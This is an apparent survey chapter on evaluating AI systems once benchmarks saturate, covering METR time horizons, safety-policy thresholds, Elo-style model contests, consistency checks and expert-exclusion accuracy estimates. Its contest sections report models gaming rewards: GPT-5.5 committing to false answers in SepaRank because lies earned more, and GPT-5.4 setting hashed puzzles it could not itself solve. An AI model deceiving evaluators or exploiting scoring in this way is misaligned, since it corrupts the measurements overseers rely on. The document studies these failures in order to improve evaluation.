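The flat stretch has little effect on the scores of today's leading models, which are far beyond it. But it shows that the relation between human time and difficulty can change as tasks get longer, and nobody has enough data on tasks over 30 hours to know whether it changes again there.

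The general trend is more secure than any single horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people usually differ. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's adjustments lowered them. This uncertainty about individual horizons is a problem for safety decisions, which usually concern one particular model.

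Human time also works less well as a measure of difficulty outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer work, such as operating programs through the screen. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks rated easy. Agents could fail short tasks that required them to react at the right moment or check something visually.

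METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

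These failures are valuable because they show a limit to what the models can do, which the older tasks no longer could. That limit depends on the graders' judgment, but METR's staff know a great deal about evaluations, and if they found every design useless, the models were probably weak at this task.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Another approach rates tasks by the abilities they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scales for this, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. On each scale, a question gets 0 if it makes no demand of that kind, 1 to 4 for increasing demands, and "5+" for level 5 and above. Each level has a written description and three example questions.

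OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales. To measure a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand no more on any other scale than on that one, and find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this level was 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Repeating this for every scale gives a profile of the system. If a system has a reasoning ability of 2 and a question demands 4, we can expect the system to fail, and we can explain why.

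Unlike an average score, these abilities do not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If the test included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, Llama's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Zhou and colleagues can also calculate a profile from one system's results alone, whereas in ordinary item response theory the estimates can change when new systems are added. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand ratings were also better than methods that work directly from the question's text at predicting which questions a model would get right.

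Zhou and colleagues say their scales "do not saturate", which is true in that the numbers have no maximum, but the questions can still run out. If a system solved every question rated 5+, the results would put no upper bound on its ability, just as they put none on the system that passed all ten tasks of difficulty 4. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding questions at level 7 or 8 for stronger systems, but somebody would first have to describe what level 7 requires and recognise a question that requires it.

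It is also unclear what the top levels mean in human terms. One scale, Volume, is tied directly to people, because it rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. The others depend on how raters interpret the descriptions and examples. Five human raters agreed fairly well with one another, and their consensus had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings. This agreement shows that the descriptions are clear, but not that the levels are correctly spaced. Zhou and colleagues want level 6 to represent twice the demand of level 3, but acknowledge that there is "no ground truth in the levels". For tasks beyond human ability, the ratings would face the problem Marro and colleagues call A4, in which people can no longer tell how hard a question is.

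### What developers use when tests run out

Upper bounds on a model's abilities matter because AI companies have built their safety policies around them. A policy names a dangerous ability and the safeguards a model must have once it has that ability. To release a model without those safeguards, the company has to argue that the model lacks the ability. One success can prove that the model has it, but showing that it doesn't requires tests that the model fails despite good elicitation.

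Anthropic ran out of such tests with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the company's policy at the time, a model would reach a level called ASL-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Automated tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of their scoring range. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do such a job, and they said no.

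The researchers were well placed to judge because they knew the job and could try the model on it. But there were only 16 of them, and all worked for the company that wanted to release the model. They could judge only the uses they had thought to try.

Outside evaluators had similar trouble in June 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to find an upper bound quickly (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. METR also considered that the results fit the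 existing trend and that Anthropic had shared a little supporting information.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly through one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

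Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for the speed of progress, called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation of research is a plausible cause.

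The speed of progress can be measured without knowing how high an ability goes, so this threshold is easier to use with very strong models. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR had no decisive evidence of the cause but thought AI was probably responsible for much of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

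Measuring the speed this way still depends on benchmarks, since the index would stop rising if models solved everything in it. Acceleration can also be observed only after models have the ability that is speeding up the research. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

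Experiments with people can provide more direct evidence. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This kind of test can show an improvement even when both models are too strong for the available benchmarks. It compares how much two models help people on a single task, so it cannot show what either model is unable to do.

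METR did not use the internal mechanisms of Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2 to fill this gap. It tested both models through an API, which returns outputs without exposing a model's weights or activations. The other evidence it names came from earlier trends and Anthropic, so its conclusions about what the models could not do rested on a few observed failures and expert judgment.

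## Ranking models against one another

A contest can measure ability even when nobody can write hard enough tasks or grade the answers, because the opponent provides the difficulty and the rules decide who wins. People still measure chess programs this way, although no person can beat them. Researchers have begun to build similar contests for language models, but finding rules that pick the right winner is much harder than in chess.

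### Elo ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Here E_A and E_B are the two players' ratings. If A is 400 points ahead, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 91%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. Draws count as half a win. The formula is item response theory in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty, so again only the difference between ratings matters.

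Elo ratings can extend far beyond human ability because the best human doesn't have to play the strongest program. Suppose the best human plays a program that is 200 points stronger, that program plays one 200 points stronger still, and so on. Each player scores about 24% against the next one up, which a few hundred games can measure quite well. After five steps, the last program is 1,000 points above the human, who would score about 0.3% against it.

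Testers kept rating chess programs in this way after the programs passed the best humans. The strongest programs now have ratings above 3,600, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Programs and humans are rated separately and rarely play each other, so the gap is only approximate. But newer programs keep beating older ones, which shows that programs are still improving.

### What a rating leaves out

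When chess programs play almost perfectly, most games end in draws, which compresses the rating scale. Suppose program A draws 98% of its games against program B and wins the other 2%. A never loses, but its average score is only 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of seven rating points. If both played perfectly, they would presumably always draw, and a better understanding of chess could not raise either rating. Testers get around this by starting games from unbalanced positions and letting each program play both sides.

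Elo also needs a clear winner. The rules of chess determine who wins, but no rule determines which of two policy memos is better. If a person or another model picks the winner, the rating partly measures that judge's preferences.

Even an accurate rating only compares models with one another. If every model in a group improved by the same amount, their ratings would not change, unless the testers kept some old versions in the group. A rank also doesn't measure what a model could do in the world. A company deciding on safeguards needs to know, for example, whether a model can automate a research job. That it usually beats last year's model doesn't help much, because both models might be able to do the job, or neither.

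### Duels with puzzles

Two groups have based contests for language models on the mathematical duels of Renaissance Italy. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1535 duel in which Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each left thirty problems with a notary and had fifty days to solve the other's. Tartaglia solved all thirty, and Fior solved none.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) had 18 models duel with programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The model that sets the puzzle must also submit an input that works. If its own input fails, the opponent gets the point. If only the opponent fails, the setter gets the point, and if both succeed, the round is a draw. Anyone can check an answer by running the code, so no judge is needed. The 918 duels cost about $2,400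 in total.

The final ranking was similar to those from ordinary benchmarks. Its rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.84 with ARC-AGI and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.4 came first, about 300 points above GPT-5.5, so it should score about 85% in matches against it.

Some of that lead may come from secret information. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, a way of scrambling data that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A model that scrambles a secret input and asks others to recover it knows the answer without having solved anything. Henniger and Poesia had each model retry its own puzzles without its notes. GPT-5.4 could not solve 99 of the 431 puzzles with which it had beaten its opponents. Those 99 puzzles were hard, but they are poor evidence that GPT-5.4 reasons better than the models it beat.

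Setting good puzzles was difficult. The setter's own input failed in 28% of rounds, and the opponent solved the puzzle in another 56%.

Xu and colleagues found something similar when 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems each and tried to solve everyone else's. Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model other than the one that wrote them, so they did not help rank the solvers. GPT-5.4 ranked first at solving problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro at setting them. The contest became harder as stronger models joined. At least one of the three best older solvers failed to solve 28% of the problems from the two newest models, compared with 8% of the problems from the other models.

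### Questions that split the field

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes SepaRank, a contest in which secret information should earn a model no points. One model, the setter, writes a yes-or-no question meant to divide a group of solvers rather than beat a single opponent, and commits to an answer. Each solver then reports a probability that the committed answer is "yes".

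The setter's reward depends on the variance of these probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. If five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.15. If the setter asks "Is the number I am thinking of odd?", sensible solvers all report 0.5, so the variance is zero and the setter earns nothing. The setter also earns nothing for a factoring problem that none of the solvers can solve.

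Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between the probability it gives for "yes" and the committed answer, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the committed answer is "yes", reporting 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 0.1 gives 0.81. A solver therefore minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually assigns to "yes". A model's total score gives equal weight to its results as setter and as solver.

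Solvers are scored against the setter's committed answer even if it is false, so no judge has to know the truth, but setters can gain by lying. *How to Measure Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes the first results. Eleven models played ten games of 20 rounds, with five solvers for each question. In one version, the setter wrote a program and committed to an answer about what the program would return. These commitments were true 87% of the time, but false ones earned 2.4 times as much. GPT-5.5 had the best score and was the least honest, sometimes committing to a true answer and sometimes to a false one on the same kind of question. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than expected, partly because it put helpful comments in 92% of its programs.

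In this version, the organisers could remove the reward for lying by scoring solvers against the program's actual output. They would again need a judge for questions in ordinary language.

SepaRank scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average on other benchmarks. But the models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly. Many of the questions were far from the limits of human knowledge. One asked whether France shares a land border with Brazil, and another asked whether the solver's own player name was on a list. When solvers could see which model had set a question, some predicted the answer from that model's past behaviour. Han and colleagues consider understanding other agents to be part of intelligence, but a safety team would want to measure it separately from the ability to do science.

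The reward may also work poorly when one model is far ahead. If one solver gives the right answer a probability of 1 and the other four give it 0.5, the variance is only 0.04, about a quarter of what the setter earned in the first example. SepaRank selects strong solvers more often as the game goes on, to focus on the top of the ranking. This helps to separate several strong models from one another, but it doesn't solve the problem when no other model is close to the best one.

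### Exams that AI sets for people

An AI system could also set questions for people. The blog essay *Measuring ASI* (2026) proposes that an AI is superintelligent, or far smarter than any human, if it can write an exam that meets three conditions:

- Human experts cannot answer the questions, even with existing tools and other AI systems.
- People can easily check and understand the answers once they see them.
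- The AI has the answer key.

The test as first stated was too easy to pass, because any program that can multiply two large primes can ask people to factor the product. The essay later added a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve the exam without its answer key. One reader suggested instead requiring a different AI, or a fresh copy of the same one, to solve it.

Two models tried the exam in February 2026, before the fourth condition was added to the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked people to find a secret 20-word sentence from the first letters of its words, its Scrabble score and the sum of its characters' computer codes. The sum in its answer key was off by 32 because Gemini had used the code for a lowercase "m", although the sentence began with a capital. Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten words and asked for the rule behind them, but when it tried to state the rule, it found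 that the first word broke it.

AI has since come much closer to meeting the conditions in mathematics. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* (2026) suggests that several results already meet them, including the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Experts had failed to settle the conjecture, and the answer was easy to check. The main difference from the proposed exam is that people wrote the question.

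An exam like this would be strong evidence that an AI could do something people can't. It wouldn't show that the AI was far smarter in general, since a system might be superhuman in algebra and mediocre elsewhere. For instance, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The exam also gives only a pass or a fail, so it couldn't rank two systems that both passed or put an upper bound on the ability of either.

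### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

The puzzle duels depend on a program to check the answers, and the exams depend on people being able to understand them. Marro and colleagues designed Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for answers too long or difficult for people to check as a whole, one of the conditions of their post-comprehension regime. People rule only on single alleged errors. The protocol has five steps:

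1. Model A writes a question and its own answer.
2. Model B can object that the question is unclear or contradictory, or that A's answer is wrong. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. B answers the question. If it gives up, A wins.
4. A either accepts B's answer, in which case B wins, or alleges a specific error.
5. A and B debate the allegation for up to five turns each, and the other models vote on it. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise people decide, and the result is dropped if they can't.

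An allegation must come with a witness, which is evidence that a judge can check by looking at a small part of the answer. The witness could be a counterexample to a claim, a mistake in one line of algebra or a test that a program fails. Model A can also win by successfully objecting that model B left out steps needed to check the answer.

In one case from the experiment, a model had to explain the significance of a sum of squares. It called the square root of this sum the "trace norm". The critic pointed out that the trace norm is a different quantity, which adds up the sizes of the numbers without squaring them. For the numbers 3 and 4, the square root of the sum of squares is 5 and the trace norm is 7. A judge could look up the definition and rule on this without reading the rest of the answer. Five of the six model judges sided with the critic. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted against the critic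 even though its own explanation said the critic was right.

The results feed into a statistical model in which the chance that an answer survives is

P(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

- β is the strength of the model that answers.
- α is the strength of the model that wrote the question. It is high if that model's questions are usually hard for others and it notices when their answers are wrong.
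- δ is how much harder this question is than the author's average question.

If β is 3, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answer has an 88% chance of surviving. On a harder question by the same author, with a δ of 1, the chance falls to 73%. Together, α and δ serve as the task difficulty in item response theory, but nobody has to judge the difficulty in advance, because all three parameters are estimated from the results of the contest. Marro and colleagues treat β as a measure of capability, but warn against using α to measure capability outside the contest, because it depends on the prompts and other details of the set-up.

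### Eight models and 44 fields of mathematics

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics and tried to answer the other models' questions. Dropping invalid questions left 1,897 results, and the answer survived in 1,226 of them. The four newest models formed a group at the top, and GPT-3.5 came last.

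The ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with three mathematics competitions from 2025, but the models were easy to tell apart. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the four newest models scored at least 89% and the other four at most 20%. A test that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the protocol can separate strong models from weak ones, but provides little evidence that it can serve its purpose of ranking the strongest models.

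The same problem affects a check on unseen questions. Ratings based on some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answer would survive. Many of these predictions must have been easy, such as that GPT-3.5 would fail a question written by GPT-5.2.

A further experiment tested whether judges can be weaker than the models they judge, as people would be if AI systems became much more capable than us. Each of the eight models in turn replaced the human judges. Even with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the ranking stayed the same, and the correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.97 for every replacement. Marro and colleagues conclude that judging single claims is easier than writing questions or answering them.

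The unchanged ranking is weak evidence for this, because people had ruled on only 44 claims about answers, or about 2% of the results. Even a judge who ruled at random might have left the order almost unchanged. Marro and colleagues also report that the weak models consistently agreed with people about the claims. That agreement is more relevant, but it comes from few cases.

The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, including those from earlier trials, or roughly half an hour per claim. This takes less time than writing new research-level tests, and most claims were never sent to the human judges.

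### Errors that no critic finds

In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a wrong answer counts as correct if nobody finds the error. Of the 1,226 answers that counted as correct, 1,201 did so because the model that wrote the question accepted them. No judge looked at these answers, and Marro and colleagues don't estimate how many were wrong.

Missed errors can change the ranking if some models' errors are harder to find than others'. Suppose model X gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and critics catch 15 of the errors, so 85 of its answers survive. Model Y gets 30 wrong, but its errors are subtler and critics catch only 10, so 90 of its answers survive. Y then ranks above X despite being less accurate. If developers trained models to win such contests, they would reward both correct answers and mistakes that are hard to notice.

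The other contests for language models are also vulnerable, except the puzzle duels, where running the code settles every round. Xu and colleagues send a problem to a verifier only if at least one solver disagrees with the author's answer, so a mistake that every model makes goes unnoticed. In SepaRank, solvers who agree with a false committed answer lose nothing. Models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, so adding more of them as critics wouldn't necessarily help.

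Marro and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and give two replies. The first is that ordinary benchmarks are imperfect too, while their protocol at least makes explicit how it can fail and leaves a record that others can inspect. FrontierMath is an example of an imperfect benchmark, since expert reviewers missed errors in its key of hundreds of answers that an AI-assisted review later found.

The second reply is that no stronger guarantee is available once people can't check whole answers. An answer that survives has only withstood the criticism so far, and better critics may refute it later. The conference version of the paper, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), compares this to a courtroom, where a claim stands until a challenger shows it is wrong.

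These replies justify using the protocol when nothing better exists, as long as people don't treat an answer's survival as proof that it's correct. But a fair ranking also requires critics to miss errors equally often for every model, and the replies don't show that they do. Researchers could test this on problems with reliable answer keys by counting how many of each model's wrong answers survive. The result might not hold for a model much stronger than its rivals, because all its critics would be weaker than it is.

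## Checking answers that nobody can grade

Contests work poorly when one model is far ahead of its rivals. Researchers can also test a model on its own, without a full answer key. They can look for contradictions between its answers, ask experts which answers are definitely wrong, or study how the model solved tasks that have become too easy for it.

### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the right probabilities, but no team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. A consistency check has the form

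P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁ and x₂ are questions and f(x) is the model's answer to x. P is a relation between the questions, such as "the first event can't happen without the second". Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers, such as "the first probability is no higher than the second". A person must be able to verify both relations but doesn't need to know any of the answers.

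Chess lets researchers try this on a system that is already far better than people. The program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. Fluri and colleagues tested it on four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the rating.
- Playing the move that Leela recommends should hardly change the rating.
- If White and Black swap positions, the rating should stay the same for the player whose turn it is.
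- If the board has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting it should make no difference.

| Rule | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |

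A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, so these errors are serious, though rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

The failure rate also depends on how hard the testers look. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse, they found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Leela remained far stronger than any human player, so a failed check proves that a system made an error but is weak evidence about its overall ability.

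Forecasting has similar rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, rewording a question should not change the answer, and the 100-metre world record predicted for a later year can't be slower than the one predicted for an earlier year. Fluri and colleagues scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule about opposites in 10.9% of cases, the rewording rule in 12.5%, and the rule about change over time in 16%. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had rates of 52.6%, 30.8% and 42%.

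GPT-4 did much worse on Bayes' rule, with strong violations in 58.8% of cases. The rule is P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), since both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. The rate is high partly because the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, while the threshold for the rule about opposites is 0.20.

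In a legal test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made some of the records better and others worse. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record but changed its decision when the record got worse.

The researchers also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a court case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's verdict, but rewording the fact it gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts. The researchers identified that fact from the model's internal attention values, so information from inside a model can help people choose better tests of its behaviour.

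### Why passing proves little

A chess program that rated every position 0 would pass all four of the chess rules. Similarly, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass several of the usual checks, including those for opposites and rewording. Adding more kinds of checks makes it harder to pass by giving the same answer every time. For example, P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B), but the 50% forecaster gets 25% on one side and 50% on the other.

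No number of consistency checks can guarantee accuracy, because false beliefs can be consistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Among real models, however, the more consistent ones are often more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's forecasts. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

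They compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Inconsistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that passed this check more often tended to be less accurate.

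Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the guaranteed profits a bettor could make from inconsistencies between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced these guaranteed profits by 15% overall, but made its answers to opposite questions less consistent.

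Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 14 events concerning a stock's return on the next trading day. They asked about each event in a separate session, then measured inconsistency as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency could therefore help rank the models, but not show how much their accuracy differed, because the largest guaranteed profit was about 100 times the smallest, while the worst Brier score was only about 10% higher than the best.

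Measured inconsistency also depends on how testers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. When they added an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, the inconsistency grew. A low inconsistency score may therefore show only that the model had a chance to make its answers fit together. The method's advantage is that testers don't have to wait for outcomes, so the researchers could apply it to stock returns up to ten years away.

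*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that current models passed simple checks almost everywhere, but that some contradicted themselves on a harder one, which required them to infer something the prompt did not state. Suppose a news source reports a claim, and the model has to judge from the source's record whether it is careful or careless. The model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The overall chance that the claim is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the model gives 60% when asked directly, the two estimates differ by 15 percentage points, so their errors must add up to at least 15 points, whatever the true probability is.

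On 90 tests of this kind, the average difference was 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Weaker models were less consistent. For every model, answers with large differences tended to be further from the truth, so this check can help users decide which answers to distrust.

However, two estimates can be close to each other and still be far from the truth. Potash had the correct probabilities and could measure each answer's error directly. On the log-odds scale used for scoring, GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times the average difference between its two estimates. Most of its error was consistent across the two estimates, so no check of this kind would have found it.

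### Experts who can only rule answers out

Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, each in a different medical field. A heart specialist may not know which disease it is but may be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgments like this.

Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The testers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that field. If the specialist says yes, the testers know the answer; otherwise, they have ruled out one option. Because they chose the specialist at random, the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

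Let A be the model's accuracy and s the share of questions on which it picked the excluded option. When the model is right, it never picks an excluded option. It is wrong on a share 1 − A of the questions, and each wrong answer has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the excluded one. So

s = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)s

If a model chooses the excluded option on 6% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.06, or 82%. Yin and colleagues write the formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the excluded option. With K = 4 and q = 0.94, this also gives 82%.

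An exclusion contains less information than a full answer, so testers need more of them. To match the precision of n full answers, they need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For the model with 82% accuracy on four options, matching 100 full answers takes about 344 exclusions. For a model with 20% accuracy on 16 options, it takes 7,100.

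The formula worked in experiments with small OpenAI models. On medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the average estimate was 77%, close to the answer key's 78%, but the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Exclusions were more useful when added to 300 full answers, reducing the standard error on MMLU-Pro from 2.4 points to 1.8.

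No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from known answers, including in their tests on medical abstracts and Japanese company reports. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well the method would work with real experts.

Real experts could make the accuracy estimate too high or too low if they choose which wrong option to exclude. They may choose an obviously wrong one that the model would rarely pick. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, and only a tenth of its wrong answers match the excluded option, compared with a third under random exclusion. The model then picks the excluded option on 3% of questions, and the formula estimates its accuracy at 91%. If the experts instead exclude the most tempting wrong option, and half of the model's wrong answers match it, the estimate falls to 55%.

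Experts may also rule out the right answer by mistake. Suppose 2% of exclusions are mistaken, and a model answers every question correctly. It will pick an excluded option 2% of the time. The formula multiplies that rate by K − 1, so the model's estimated accuracy is 94% with four options and only 70% with 16. This is a serious problem if the aim is to recognise a model that is better than the experts. In Manheim's example, doctors reject a drug that would work, and choosing that drug would count against the model here as well.

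The method gives an absolute accuracy with a margin of error, which neither a contest nor a consistency check can do. But it depends on specialists in different fields knowing enough between them for one to confirm the right option and the others to rule out the rest. It can therefore test a model on questions that no single person can answer, but not on questions that the specialists couldn't answer even together.

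### How models solve easy tasks

Transcripts of easy tasks can also help predict how models will do on harder ones. For *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers at LASR Labs and other institutions tested this on past models, pretending that the harder tasks did not yet exist:

1. They grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. The models from one half-year served as references for predicting the abilities of those from the next.
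2. They treated a task as easy if the three best reference models had all solved it, and as hard otherwise.
3. They measured every model's ability on the hard tasks with item response theory, and kept the new models' results out of the predictions.
4. They showed a judge two correct solutions to the same easy task and asked which came from the more capable model. The judge was one of the three best reference models, and it saw each pair in both orders.
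5. They converted the judge's preferences into an estimate of each new model's ability.

The conversion uses comparisons between reference models, whose abilities the researchers already know, to find out how sensitive the judge is:

log(wins / losses) = k × (difference in ability)

Suppose k is 2, and the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in 75% of comparisons. The natural logarithm of 75/25 is about 1.1, and dividing by k gives 0.55, so the new model should be about 0.55 units above the reference. The final estimate combines many such comparisons and pulls the result somewhat towards the references' average.

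For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 from assuming that every new model matched the references' average. Squaring makes the improvement look larger, since the typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The baseline is also weak, because new models are usually better than old ones and allowing for normal progress would reduce its error.

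An error of half a unit is still large for comparing similar models. The study's overall estimates of science ability for the eight models from early 2026 spanned only about half a unit, roughly the same as the typical error for those models. The method did better in coding, where it reduced the squared error from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where the error fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In mathematics and science, the improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the predictions.

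The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to see what the judges relied on. Without the models' reasoning, which many companies hide, the squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity, and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the record of tool use, such as commands and their results, raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but had almost no effect in coding. In a coding test without any reasoning text, the method still beat the simple assumption for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

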